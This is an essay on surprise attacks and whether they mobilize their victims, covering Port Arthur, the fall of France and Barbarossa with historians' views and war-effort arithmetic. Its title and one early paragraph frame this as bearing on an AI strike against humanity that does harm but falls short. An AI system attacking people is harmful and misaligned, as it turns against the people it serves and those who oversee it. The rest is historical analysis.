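# Surprise Attacks That Mobilized Their Victims: Pearl Harbor, Barbarossa, 9/11 and the Question of a Partial AI Strike

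## What a surprise blow can do to the side it hits

States have opened many of the wars of the past 120 years with surprise attacks on opponents who had not prepared for them. Japan struck the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in 1904 and the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in Operation Barbarossa in June 1941, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Non-state groups have also launched surprise attacks, as al-Qaeda did with hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001. Nearly all of these attackers achieved surprise, but far fewer got the outcome they wanted. Some of the victims came out of the first weeks angrier and more united, and were soon much better armed than before.

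Some people who worry about artificial intelligence expect that an AI attack that did harm but fell short of victory would rouse governments and publics much as Pearl Harbor roused the United States. Others doubt it. Judging the comparison requires knowing why shock unites some societies and breaks others.

In *Backfire*, Helfstein (2011) studied centrally planned surprise attacks from 1950 to 1990 and found that the attackers usually caught their opponents unprepared but rarely achieved their strategic goals. The attacks did not deter the victims from fighting or make the wars less deadly, even though a first strike is meant to leave the other side less able or less willing to hit back. The most damaging surprises preceded particularly bloody wars. Helfstein explains this with prospect theory, a psychological theory that people facing a loss accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. A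 government that has just lost half its air force, for example, may fight on at odds it would have refused a week earlier.

In *Transformation and Strategic Surprise*, Gray (2005) likewise finds few cases where strategic surprise brought decisive victory, and makes an exception only for a large nuclear attack.

The defeat of a surprise attacker is poor evidence of *backlash*, by which I mean that the attacked side fights harder or commits more than it would have without the attack. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, argues that surprise attracts the weaker side in a conflict. While the surprise lasts, the opponent is in effect absent, and the attacker can do things it could never do against an alert defender. Once the surprise wears off, the war becomes a contest of attrition, which the stronger side wins. If Wirtz is right, some surprise attackers lose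 because they were weaker all along, and the victim's anger need not have contributed.

### Surprise, and the two things it is for

*Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes the American political scientist Richard Betts, who writes that surprise occurs when the victim "does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike." Ariel Levite, cited in Barnea's *Strategic Surprise* (2025), defines it more broadly, as essentially a sudden realization that one has been acting on a mistaken picture of the threat. By that definition, Egypt's 1977 peace initiative was also a surprise. Azar Gat, a professor of national security at Tel Aviv University, uses "strategic surprise" only for surprise at the very beginning of a war in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, a 2024 article for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies.

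Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, count a surprise as strategic only if it warrants a major response or a shift of policy. That definition may suit planners, but it would be useless for studying backlash, because any victim that did little or surrendered might be left out of the sample. It is safer to use *strategic surprise* in the narrower sense of an attack at the start of a war that catches the victim unprepared for whether, when, where or how it comes.

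Surprise in this sense comes in degrees. As Cancian (2018) points out in *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting*, the Americans expected a war with Japan in 1941 but did not foresee where it would start. Before Barbarossa, the Soviets did not foresee when Germany would attack. In 1950, American commanders knew that China was able to intervene in the Korean War but saw no reason for it to do so.

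An attacker can hope to destroy the enemy's means of resistance with the opening blow, or to break its will to resist while much of those means survive. In the standard example of the first, on the opening morning of the June 1967 war, about 200 Israeli aircraft destroyed more than 400 Egyptian ones, according to Barnea. France in 1940 is an example of the second. It had more and better tanks than Germany, according to Cancian, who quotes the historian Marc Bloch, then a French staff officer, on his own army: "They thought that everything was lost, and, therefore, acquiesced in the loss."

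Attackers often hope that a first blow will leave the enemy unable or unwilling to resist. Gray writes that some people in Washington hoped for this from the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003. That attack surprised nobody, and Gray uses it to separate surprise from *surprise effect*. He also cites the Battle of Messines in June 1917. The British shelled the German lines for more than two weeks beforehand, so the Germans knew an attack was coming, but nineteen mines and overwhelming fire still stunned them long enough for the British to take the ground. Gray thinks the victim largely controls the effects of a surprise, even though the attacker controls the surprise itself.

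This seems truer of the will to fight than of the means. An attacker can photograph and count wrecked aircraft, but people on the other side decide afterwards whether to go on fighting, and they are deciding about an enemy who has just attacked them.

### Resolve, unity, capacity

People use the word mobilization loosely for at least three changes in a country under attack.

*Resolve* is the willingness of people and leaders to accept losses and hardship rather than give in. Pollsters measure it by asking whether to fight on or negotiate, and they measure it better when the question specifies the losses or hardship to expect. Where there are no trustworthy polls, historians look at behaviour: how many people volunteer, how many desert, and how many surrender while they still have ammunition.

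Political unity is shared support for those in charge. Evidence of it includes approval ratings, votes in the legislature, opposition parties joining the government, and workers calling off strikes. Much of it may be a *rally effect*, a sudden and usually temporary rise in support for leaders and institutions after an outside threat or attack. Telling a pollster that you approve of the president requires no sacrifice, so a thirty-point jump in approval is weak evidence that people will accept higher taxes or conscription.

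The third change is released capacity. *Latent capacity* is the people, factories and money that could serve a war effort but do not yet do so, and *mobilization*, strictly, is the conversion of that capacity into armed force and war production. Mobilization is measured by weapons built, people in uniform, and the share of national output or of the budget that goes to the war. A country can have any one of the three changes without the others. For example, a united public may never see its factories converted, and a dictatorship can convert factories without much public unity. Enlistment is an awkward measure because it reflects two of the changes at once, since a volunteer shows resolve and also leaves a place elsewhere in the economy to join the war effort.

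For released capacity there is simple accounting. Let $Y$ be a country's yearly output and $s$ the share of it devoted to war, so that the war effort is $W = sY$. Suppose a blow destroys a fraction $d$ of output, and the victim then raises the share from $s_0$ to $s_1$. The new effort relative to the old is

$$\frac{W_1}{W_0} = (1-d)\,\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

If a blow destroys a tenth of the victim's output and provokes it into doubling the share it devotes to the war, the victim puts $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ times as much into the war as before, despite being poorer. When a fraction $d$ of output is destroyed, the share $s$ has to rise by a factor of $1/(1-d)$ to keep the war effort at its previous level. That factor is about 1.11 when a tenth of output is gone, 2 when half is gone and 10 when nine tenths are gone. If the blow instead destroys the victim's will to fight and $s$ falls to zero, the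 victim puts nothing into the war, however much output survives.

The formula flatters the victim in three ways.

There is a ceiling on $s$, because a country has to keep its population alive and working. If it produces 100 and needs 60 for this, at most 40 can go to war. If an attack destroys 10 of its output, the ceiling drops to 30, so a 10% loss of output cuts the maximum war effort by 25%. This hardly matters to a country that was spending 5 on war, since it can still increase its effort sixfold, but a country that was spending 35 has to cut back. A material backlash is therefore mostly possible for countries that were far from their limit when they were attacked.

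The victim also needs time to replace its losses, because $W$ is a yearly flow and a raid on ships or airfields destroys a stock. If the raid destroys as much equipment as the victim used to produce in a year, replacing it at 1.8 times the old rate takes nearly seven months. An attacker who can finish the war in that time has no reason to care about the share.

Many victims had seen some danger and were already arming, so some of the increase might have happened without an attack. If the share would have risen by half anyway, the attack accounts for a factor of $1.8/1.5 = 1.2$ rather than the full 1.8. That is still backlash, but much less of it, and the size of the correction depends on a guess about how much the share would have risen without the attack.

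### Thirteen openings

Gat claims that every attempt at strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded, and he thinks few people know this, even among those who study the subject. He ties it to mechanization, which for the first time allowed a stunning blow at the start of a war. His cases follow.

| Year | Attacker | Attacked side |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Japan | Russia |
| 1941 | Germany | Soviet Union |
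| 1941 | Japan | United States |
| 1950 | North Korea | South Korea |
| 1950 | China | UN forces in Korea |
| 1956 | Israel | Egypt |
| 1962 | China | India |
| 1967 | Israel | Egypt |
| 1968 | Soviet Union | Czechoslovakia |
| 1973 | Egypt and Syria | Israel |
| 1980 | Iraq | Iran |
| 1982 | Argentina | Britain, in the Falkland Islands |
| 1990 | Iraq | Kuwait |

Success here means only that the attack caught the other side unprepared. Israel won its 1967 war in six days, but Germany and Japan, which attacked in 1941, ended up under occupation. The list also does not fit well with the idea that surprise is a weapon of the weak, since the Soviet Union in 1968 and Iraq in 1990 were far stronger than the countries they invaded.

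Scholars give several reasons why warnings of surprise attack fail so regularly. Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), found that the clues were scattered among government agencies. Some got lost in the noise of signals that pointed to a Japanese move southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy kept others from circulating. Betts, in *Surprise Attack* (1982), blames political leaders for not believing the warnings their intelligence services give them. Stalin had abundant warning in 1941 but thought he could avert the attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. Gat adds that even an army massed in plain view may only be bluffing, exercising or afraid of being attacked itself. Wirtz cites Michael Handel's paradox that the more reckless a plan is, the less the victim believes in it, and so the less risky it becomes.

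Gat expects two objections to the perfect record of success he reports. The first is that some failed attempts may be unknown. He replies that historians know the wars of the century too well for that. The second is that attackers who see that the other side is ready may wait for a better time. Gat grants that they can, but still finds it astonishing that every decision to go ahead ended in success.

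I find his answer to the first objection fair and his answer to the second weak. If attackers strike only when they think the surprise is intact, and they judge that fairly well, an unbroken run of successful surprises is about what we should expect. A list of wars also leaves out any war that an alert defender prevented. The record supports the claim that attackers who strike at the start of a war nearly always find the victim unready. It does not show that no victim can ever be ready, and Gat does not claim this. In his rejoinder to Barnea he insists that warning can be partial. Israel misread Syria in 1973, but it had seen enough to raise the number of its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, and he thinks the heights would otherwise have fallen. He also allows a later exception, the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which American intelligence announced in advance and dated to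 within two days.

The selection problem matters less for the question of backlash. All thirteen cases involved surprise, but the victims' fates differed enormously, so surprise alone cannot explain the difference.

### What to ask of each case

The difference has to come from elsewhere, and six questions cover most of the candidates.

1. *What means of resistance survive beyond the attacker's reach?* This sets the $(1-d)Y$ of the formula and also the time available to use it. Gray thinks that Britain and the Soviet Union would have fallen along with France in 1940 and 1941 if water and sheer distance had not given them time to recover.

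2. *What does the victim expect from giving in?* People weigh the costs of fighting against the life they think they would have after surrender. An enemy who offers tolerable terms makes resistance look expensive. One who seems to intend murder or enslavement leaves very little on the other side of the scale, even for citizens who dislike their own government.

3. *Can leaders still command and be heard?* Somebody has to raise the share. Attackers know this, and Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* describes how Israel went after Iran's military and nuclear leadership at the opening of its campaign in June 2025. Without orders and news, soldiers and officials have to guess whether anyone else is still fighting. *Collapse*, the end of organized resistance because soldiers, citizens or leaders stop contributing to it, can start from such guesses.

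4. *Is the attacker known?* The aircraft over Pearl Harbor carried Japan's red discs on their wings. *Attribution*, establishing who or what carried out an attack, took no effort that morning. Anger without an address is harder to turn into policy, and a doubtful address gives those who would rather not fight a respectable reason to wait.

5. *How divided was the country before?* The kind of division probably matters more than the amount. An attack can settle a quarrel about whether the enemy is dangerous. It does less for a quarrel about who has the right to rule, and there some citizens may see an opening. Attackers get this wrong in both directions, and Russia's surprise at Ukrainian resilience in 2022 is a recent instance.

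6. *Does help come from outside?* Aid adds a term to the accounting, $W = s(1-d)Y + A$, and $A$ can matter more than everything else in the equation. It may also work on resolve, since people hold out longer when they expect relief. Kuwait could do almost nothing for itself in August 1990. It got its country back because other states sent their armies.

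## Why attackers trusted the first blow: Port Arthur to the fall of France, 1904–1941

Anyone planning a surprise attack in 1941 could draw on two recent examples of a great power giving up early. Russia made peace with Japan in 1905 although the fighting had barely touched its own territory, and France asked Germany for terms in June 1940 although it still had a navy and an empire. Planners could also draw on air-power writers who, in the years between, had developed a theory of how a nation's will could fail before its armed forces did.

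### Port Arthur, 1904

Port Arthur was an ice-free harbour on the Manchurian coast that Russia had bullied China into leasing as a naval base. Japan would accept Russian control of Manchuria in return for a free hand in Korea, but according to History Today's *Japan's Attack on Port Arthur*, the Russian government wanted both and was confident of winning any war easily. Japan broke off the talks on 6 February 1904. Two nights later, without declaring war, it sent ten destroyers to attack the Russian fleet anchored at Port Arthur.

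The destroyers fired sixteen torpedoes, and the three that hit put Russia's two best battleships and a cruiser out of action for weeks. The next day Admiral Tōgō brought up his main fleet, believing that the Russians were paralysed, but the Russian ships and shore batteries drove him off. Neither side lost a ship. Tōgō then tried three times to block the harbour by sinking old steamers in its mouth, but failed each time. In May, Russian mines sank two of his six battleships in a single day. Japan eventually took the port, and the fleet inside it, by a five-month siege on land in which its army suffered about 58,000 casualties.

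So the surprise gave Japan some time at sea, and not much else. The attack destroyed practically none of Russia's output.

The Russian public responded much as the American public would in 1941. *Enthusiasm at St Petersburg* (Star, Christchurch, 1904) describes immense crowds cheering outside the Winter Palace on 9 February while the Tsar prayed for victory inside. On Saturday 13 February the Daily Mail's correspondent wrote that defeat had infuriated the whole empire. His dispatches, reprinted in a New Zealand paper that April as *Russia and Japan*, describe thousands of schoolboys and students marching bareheaded along the Nevsky Prospect, women giving their jewellery to departing soldiers, and students and workmen volunteering for the front. On the same Saturday, though, many thousands attended the funeral of the writer Nikolai Mikhailovsky, where speakers attacked the government for taking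 the country into war and the police could not stop them.

This early enthusiasm is better evidence of a rally effect than of resolve. St Petersburg still expected an easy victory, according to RFE/RL's *How War With Japan 120 Years Ago Accelerated The Fall*, so the people cheering had not yet had to consider what they might lose in the war.

The defeats that followed ended the rally. By April, as New Zealand Herald's *Russia's Internal Troubles* (1904) records, the authorities had excluded three hundred girls from St Petersburg high schools for joining seditious demonstrations. In December The Spectator reported students of both sexes rioting in the capital under ten red flags. The revolutionary W. S. Woytinsky, then nineteen, remembers in *The First Storm Over Russia* that people came to discuss the enemy's gains with an undertone of relief, because each defeat seemed to bring peace closer.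 As an opponent of the Tsar, he may have generalized from his own circle, but The Insider's *A small victorious revolution* emphasizes that defeat also alienated staunch supporters of the autocracy.

On Bloody Sunday, in January 1905, troops in St Petersburg fired on a peaceful march, and strikes, peasant risings and mutinies followed. The Japanese destroyed another Russian fleet at Tsushima in late May. A few days later a Times correspondent reported, in a dispatch printed as *Russia Wants War to the Bitter End*, that a large majority of the Imperial Council had voted to continue the war. On 8 June Russia agreed to negotiate. In the peace treaty, signed that September in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, it gave up much of its position in the Far East and half of Sakhalin (Russian Life, 2015), but it paid no indemnity.

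General Kuropatkin, who had commanded in Manchuria for most of the war, always maintained that Russia was wrong to make peace. He wrote that by September 1905 it had a million seasoned men in the field, and that disorder at home had robbed them of victory. The Spectator (1909) was not persuaded, because Russia had already had the larger army at Liaoyang in August 1904, with 179 battalions against perhaps 120, and had lost that battle too. The objection is fair, since unused resources don't show that a country could have won, and a government that had lost every major battle had some reason to doubt that more men would help. But when Russia settled, Japan was close to its own limit. It was short of money and officers, and had itself asked President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate.

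It is also hard to say how much of the revolution was due to the war. World History Encyclopedia's *Russian Revolution of 1905* quotes figures showing that the army dealt with 19 disturbances in 1893, 271 in 1901 and 522 in 1902, all before the war. The liberal campaign for reform began in the autumn of 1904, and 1914-1918-online's *Revolution of 1905 (Russian Empire)* links it both to the disastrous war and to the appointment of a milder interior minister after his predecessor's assassination. The war seems to have sped up a conflict that was already well under way.

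### Douhet's chain from bombs to surrender

Russia's will to fight gave way over sixteen months. In *The Command of the Air* (1921, reprinted 1983), the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that aircraft could break a country's will in days.

Douhet argues that modern war draws in whole populations, and that bombers can reach all of them by flying over the front. He considers defence hopeless, because a defender with twenty places to protect needs twenty times the attacker's strength. The attacker should therefore strike first and without warning, destroying enemy aircraft on the ground and the factories that make them. Once it has what he calls command of the air, it should attack the cities.

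His calculation assumes that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas destroys everything within 25 metres. A target with a radius of 250 metres has $(250/25)^2 = 100$ times that area, so it needs 10 tonnes. The bomb casings double the weight to 20 tonnes, which a squadron of ten aircraft can carry. A force of 1,000 bombers has a hundred such squadrons, and if half of them fly each day, they can destroy fifty city centres a day.

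The rest of the argument is about how civilians react to bombing. Explosives wreck the buildings, incendiaries set fire to what is left, and gas keeps the firemen away. News of the attack reaches cities that have not yet been hit. Officials cannot keep order, and workers abandon the factories. Crowds flee to the countryside, where the sight of a single aircraft is enough to cause a stampede. Finally the people, "driven by the instinct of self-preservation," rise up and demand peace before their army and navy have finished mobilizing.

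Douhet was proud of his logic, which he compared to the mathematics that led astronomers to an unseen planet, but his evidence was much weaker. One of his examples was the town of Treviso, where Austro-Hungarian airmen dropped about 1,500 bombs in 32 raids between 1916 and 1918. He estimated that the bombs weighed 75 tonnes in total, and argued that dropping them all in one day would have wiped out the town and most of its people. The early raids killed thirty civilians, the rest evacuated, and Douhet reported no revolt. He also mentioned a panic in Brescia, where a mourner at a funeral for air-raid victims mistook a bird for an enemy plane. His main historical example was the end of the First World War. The losing side had won most of the great battles, he said, but its armies disbanded or surrendered once civilian morale gave way.

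Even if that account of 1918 is right (many historians would say the German army was beaten in the field that summer), the collapse took more than four years of blockade and heavy casualties. Douhet answered that speed makes up for quantity. He claimed that half of the war's destruction would have been enough if inflicted within three months, and a quarter if inflicted within eight days. He gives no derivation for these figures, although his theory depends on them. If people adapt to bombing, or if a fast blow mainly makes them angry, then concentrating the destruction gains the attacker much less than he assumed.

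The last step of Douhet's argument is also doubtful because it requires a society so broken that its officials cannot run a railway, but still able to organize an uprising and force its government to make peace. Frightened people who have lost their homes tend to need food and shelter, which usually come from the government, so bombing could at least as easily make them more dependent on the state.

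An essay in the Italian volume *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* observes that airmen assumed, with little concrete proof, that bombing would break civilian morale. The idea spread anyway. The US Army's air school had a translation of Douhet by 1923, and in 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the bomber would always get through. Historians still dispute how much of this was due to Douhet, since others had similar ideas. By 1941, many educated officers considered it close to established fact that civilians were the weak point of a modern state.

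### France, June 1940

France had been at war with Germany for eight months when the offensive began on 10 May 1940, so it was not a victim of strategic surprise in the sense used here, although it failed to foresee that the main thrust would come through the Ardennes forest. The campaign is therefore missing from Gat's list for INSS. But it was still fresh in people's minds, and it was the most impressive recent example of a great power giving up.

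By 14 June, when German troops entered Paris, France had lost its best divisions in Belgium and most of its industrial north. It still had the south, one of the largest navies in the world, almost undamaged, and an empire with more inhabitants than France itself. Hundreds of aircraft were able to fly to North Africa, where the commander, General Noguès, at first wanted to continue the war. But North Africa had hardly any arms industry, so nearly everything would have had to come from outside. France could have fought on, but only as a dependant of Britain and, with luck, the United States.

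The cabinet had two ways to stop the fighting in France. The army could capitulate, as the Dutch army had done in May, while the government left and continued the war from abroad. Or the government could ask for an armistice, an agreement between states that would take France out of the war. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted to keep fighting, and when that became impossible at home he favoured a capitulation. General Weygand, the commander-in-chief, had been calling for an armistice since 12 June. He refused to capitulate because he thought it dishonourable for the army to take the blame while the politicians left. Marshal Pétain, the deputy prime minister and hero of the previous war, declared that he would not leave French soil.

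Weygand also feared revolution. On 13 June he told ministers that the Communists had seized power in Paris. The interior minister, Georges Mandel, telephoned the prefect of police there and found that this was untrue.

On 15 June another minister, Camille Chautemps, proposed that France ask what the German terms would be. This suited the waverers because it let them move towards an armistice without saying they wanted one. Reynaud counted thirteen ministers for the proposal and six against. Britain, which had agreed with France that neither would make a separate peace, consented to an inquiry only if the French fleet sailed for British ports. The next day it offered a complete political union of the two countries, but most of the French cabinet was not interested. Reynaud resigned that evening. Pétain replaced him and asked for terms the same night.

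At midday on 17 June, before France and Germany had agreed on any terms, Pétain announced on the radio that the fighting must cease, and many soldiers stopped fighting. Germany captured over one and a half million French soldiers in the campaign, a large share of them in its last days. This is perhaps the clearest case of leaders using their authority to end resistance.

The armistice terms looked bearable. Germany would occupy about three-fifths of France, but a French government would survive, with an unoccupied zone in the south, a small army and the whole empire. The fleet would disarm, and Germany promised not to use it. Hitler had kept the terms moderate to prevent the fleet and the colonies from carrying on the war. Pétain's ministers accepted them partly because they expected Britain to lose within weeks and a general peace to follow. Britain fought on, and the occupation proved ruinously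 expensive.

Historians have long disagreed about how deep the causes of France's defeat went. One tradition blames a sick society, citing the street violence of 1934, the hatred that part of the right felt for the left-wing Popular Front government of 1936, and Reynaud's majority of one vote when he took office in March 1940. In *Strange Defeat*, written in 1940, Marc Bloch was severe on the generals but also accused the country's classes of having failed one another. Jean-Baptiste Duroselle called his 1979 history of French policy in the 1930s *La Décadence*. Ernest May, in *Strange Victory* (2000), and Julian Jackson, in *The Fall of France* (2003), put far more weight on the military campaign. France had rearmed heavily and gone to war in 1939 without enthusiasm but with fairly broad consent. It lost because its high command sent its best forces to the wrong place and could not react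 in time.

These historians are partly answering different questions. The military account explains much better why France lost the battle, since a united country with the same plan would probably have lost it too. It does not explain why the government chose an armistice, when the Dutch and Norwegian governments had gone to London after losing their battles. Defeat forced the French government to choose, but the outcome had a lot to do with who was making the decision, and some of those people's long-standing dislike of the Republic helped decide it. On 10 July the French parliament voted by 569 to 80 to give Pétain full powers, and he used them to replace the Republic with an authoritarian state.

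### Two successes and what they were worth

The six questions from the previous section give similar answers for both countries.

| | Russia, 1904–1905 | France, June 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Means out of reach | Almost the whole country, but one single-track railway to the front | The south, the fleet and the empire, but little arms industry |
| Expected cost of giving in | Influence in Manchuria and Korea, some territory | Occupation of the north until a peace that seemed near |
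| Leaders able to command | Yes, with growing trouble from strikes and mutinies | Yes, and they ordered an end to the fighting |
| Attacker known | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier division | Severe, about who should rule | Severe, about who should rule |
| Outside help | Loans, but no ally in the field | A British ally with little left to send |

Russia was allied with France, but Britain's 1902 treaty with Japan obliged Britain to enter the war if a second power joined Russia. Many Russians blamed Britain for the war. *Another Attempt to Block Port Arthur* quotes a Berlin paper's correspondent who found people of every class convinced that Japan was merely Britain's agent.

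Attackers could conclude from this that a large state with a discontented population was weaker than its resources suggested, and that if they hit it hard at the start and kept winning, its government would settle long before it ran out of men or factories. Some in Tokyo remembered the precedent personally. Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the Japanese fleet in 1941, had fought at Tsushima as a young officer. For leaders in Berlin, the precedent was the defeat of France a year earlier.

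Neither Port Arthur nor the fall of France really shows a first blow breaking a nation's will. The attack on Port Arthur rallied the Russians, and the revolution came after a long series of defeats. France had been at war for months, and its government gave up only after losing the decisive battle. Both governments eventually settled, which is what one would expect if a sudden shock breaks a nation's resolve, but equally if governments settle when they keep losing battles and the peace terms look acceptable. These cases, and any more like them, therefore can't help anyone choose between the two explanations. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who cannot be sure of winning the later battles or does not intend to offer acceptable terms.

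Planners also had counterexamples. Japan's army had expected to settle its war in China within a few months of July 1937, but was still fighting there four years later. The Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939 and set up a puppet government of Finnish Communists, apparently hoping that Finnish workers would welcome it. The hope seemed plausible, since Finland had fought a civil war between left and right only 21 years earlier, but almost nobody joined. The Finns fought for 105 days and lost territory but kept their independence. Britain had kept fighting since the fall of France, even though Germany bombed its cities for much of that time. A planner who looked at all of these wars, and not only the two that ended well for the attacker, would have had much less reason to count on a collapse.

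## Barbarossa: how the Soviet Union mobilized while its economy shrank, 1941–1942

In a directive of December 1940, Hitler told the German armed forces to crush the Soviet Union in a quick campaign. He reportedly said that they had only to kick in the door and the whole rotten building would come crashing down. An early staff study had allowed nine to seventeen weeks for the campaign, and the army ordered winter clothing only for the divisions that would stay on as occupiers.

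There were reasons to expect the Soviet Union to collapse quickly. Russia had fallen apart in the previous war while facing only a small part of the German army. Stalin had purged his officer corps in 1937 and 1938, and in the winter of 1939–40 the Red Army had struggled against Finland. Germany also needed the war to be short. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1992) explains in *Barbarossa* that Germany invaded with limited stocks of weapons and low rates of output. A long war would have meant asking German civilians for sacrifices, and Hitler thought his regime too fragile for that.

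On 3 July 1941, less than two weeks after the invasion began, General Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary that the campaign was probably already won. On 11 August he noted that the staff had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had so far counted 360.

### The first six months

By December 1941 the Germans had taken Kiev, besieged Leningrad and reached the outskirts of Moscow. Harrison puts the Soviet military dead at 1.75 million by the end of the year, apparently not counting prisoners. The Germans had captured more than three million men, most of whom later died in captivity. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the Soviet planning commission, wrote after the war that the territory lost by November had held about two-fifths of the country's population and produced more than 60% of its coal and nearly 60% of its steel.

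Germany also suffered more casualties than it had planned for. Its army had 750,000 by December, including nearly 200,000 dead. The whole western campaign of 1940 had caused about 156,000 German casualties, including 30,000 dead.

Stalin was to blame for some of the Soviet losses. Military doctrine required the army to meet an invader at the frontier and counter-attack at once. The regime had accused officers who argued for giving ground and defending in depth of conspiring with the Nazis, and had shot or imprisoned them. Many of the specialized arms factories stood in the exposed south and west. Nobody had prepared to move them, because it had become treasonous to suggest that an invader might get that far.

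### Improvising a war economy

Stalin's engagement diary shows him in constant meetings with generals and officials during the first days of the war. By 28 June the defeats had temporarily broken his will, and he withdrew to his country house near Moscow. When senior members of the Politburo came to ask him to head a war cabinet, he seems to have thought they were there to arrest him. This account comes from recollections published long afterwards, so its details are uncertain, but the State Defence Committee was formed on 30 June, with Stalin in charge and only one soldier among its members. Stalin's colleagues had brought him back to lead the war, whereas in a similar crisis a year earlier the French cabinet had let a prime minister who wanted to fight on give way to one who did not.

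His collapse was also shorter than legend has it. Harrison (2009), in *Industry and the Economy*, notes that on the second day of the war Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armour, at Mariupol, and set up a committee to organize the removal of industry from the war zone. These orders make little sense unless he already thought the Germans might advance far into the country and the war might be long.

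The evacuation was unplanned. More than 1,500 enterprises moved east by the end of 1941, nearly half of them to the Urals. Together with a smaller wave in 1942, they may have accounted for up to an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets. Managers had to keep factories producing for as long as possible but dismantle them before the Germans arrived. Railways that were carrying troops and ammunition west had to carry machinery back, often to places that lacked housing, power or workers. Looters robbed some of the trains. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, but some plants that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they lacked workers.

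The formal planning system was of little help. Planners kept drawing up programmes for factories and supplies that by then existed only on paper. Individual leaders took over particular tasks, such as evacuation or converting civilian plants, and used their personal authority to get them done. At Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, engineers needed a heavy press to stamp parts for tank turrets. Installing one normally took four to six months. The managers brought camp beds and food into the plant so that the crew could work without the usual breaks, and had the press running within a fortnight. The manager who told this story had good reason to exaggerate, but local initiative of this kind was common. Many factories and towns had drawn up their own mobilization plans before the war, and began to carry them out without waiting for Moscow.

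Harrison (1998) estimates in *The Soviet Union* that the armed forces grew from an average of 5 million people in 1940 to 7.1 million in 1941 and 11.3 million in 1942. Between 1940 and 1942 the working population under Soviet control fell from 87 million to 55 million, and the number of people working in agriculture halved. Hundreds of thousands of housewives, students and pensioners volunteered for war work. The average industrial week rose from 41 to 48 hours in 1940, and to 54 or 55 hours in 1942. By November 1941 almost half the population depended on rationing for bread, meat, fats and sugar. Only soldiers and workers in the most dangerous jobs got enough from their rations to live on, and everyone else had to grow or buy the rest.

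The regime also changed what it asked people to fight for. It said less about class enemies and released some of the military and economic leaders it had imprisoned. From the autumn of 1941 its propaganda presented the tsars' army, which it had previously portrayed as an instrument of oppression, as a force of national liberation. These appeals did not affect everyone equally. Harrison retells the story of Włodzimierz Brus, a Polish refugee who was making gloves for soldiers in a factory at Saratov. In January 1943 the workers were ordered to make epaulettes instead, because Stalin had restored the imperial badges of rank. Brus was shocked, since that army had held down Poland, but his Russian workmates were delighted and worked harder.

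### Output up, economy down

Harrison gives these monthly averages for 1941.

| Monthly output | First half of 1941 | Second half of 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| Tanks | 300 | 800 |
| Guns and mortars | nearly 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Rifles | 175,000 | 270,000 |

The figure of 3,300 aircraft is almost certainly too high. The same paper reports a little over 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter and barely 1,000 in the fourth, an average of about 1,600. Aircraft production therefore rose by something like 60% between the two halves of the year, rather than tripling.

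The rest of the economy was collapsing. From the first half of 1941 to the second, supplies of coal and electric power fell by a third, and those of iron and steel by as much as half. The grain harvest was two-fifths smaller than in 1940. Arms factories needed steel, power and fed workers, so the shortages soon affected them too, at a time when many plants were in transit on railway wagons. In December the aircraft industry met 39% of its programme and aero-engine makers 24% of theirs. Output of the two best tanks, the T-34 and the KV, fell from 540 a month to 400. In early January 1942 shell production was at 20–30% of plan.

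The front was using up equipment faster than factories could replace it. A Red Army gun lasted about 18 weeks in the field and a combat aircraft three months. At the worst point that winter, the front was losing a sixth of its aircraft and a seventh of its guns in a typical week. Harrison considers this the worst moment of the war, measured by the gap between what the army needed and what it received. It came during the battle for Moscow, in which the Red Army stopped the Germans and drove them back.

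In December 1941 the Soviet side was relying mainly on the men it had called up, on weapons already made, and on the enemy being far from home without winter clothes. New weapons from the Urals helped win later battles, but the relocated factories would have made no difference if those men had stopped fighting in the autumn. The usual story of a country saved by its factories is therefore incomplete.

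The accounting formula from the first section shows what happened over a longer period. *The USSR and Total War* (Harrison 2005) estimates Soviet GDP in 1990 international dollars, and Harrison's 1998 study gives defence's share of output at prewar prices. The shares below exclude the part of the war effort that foreign aid could have covered.

| Year | GDP, billion dollars | Defence share of GDP | War effort, 1940 = 1 |
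|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 417 | 17.3% | 1.0 |
| 1941 | 359 | 28.1% | 1.4 |
| 1942 | 274 | 56.2% | 2.1 |
| 1943 | 305 | 50.8% | 2.1 |

For 1942 the sum is

$$\frac{W_{1942}}{W_{1940}}=\frac{274}{417}\times\frac{56.2}{17.3}\approx 2.1.$$

Soviet output had fallen by 34%, so defence's share of it had to rise by a factor of 1.52 just to keep the war effort at its 1940 level. The share rose by a factor of 3.25. Including foreign aid, and assuming all imports went to defence, the total war effort was 2.3 times its 1940 level in 1942 and 2.6 times in 1943.

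The size of the increase in the defence share depends on which prices are used. Soviet officials calculated during the war that the share rose from 19% in 1940 to 38% in 1942 at the prices of the day, but to 57% at prewar prices. The two results differ because weapons became cheaper as factories made more of them, while food prices on the free market multiplied. Some sources give 15% for 1940, but that is a share of a narrower measure of output, at the prices of the day. Comparing it with the 61% usually quoted for 1942 would exaggerate the increase.

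The Soviet Union was already rearming fast, so the attack did not cause all of this increase. If the Soviet war effort would have grown by 50% by 1942 without it, the attack multiplied that effort by about $2.1/1.5=1.4$.

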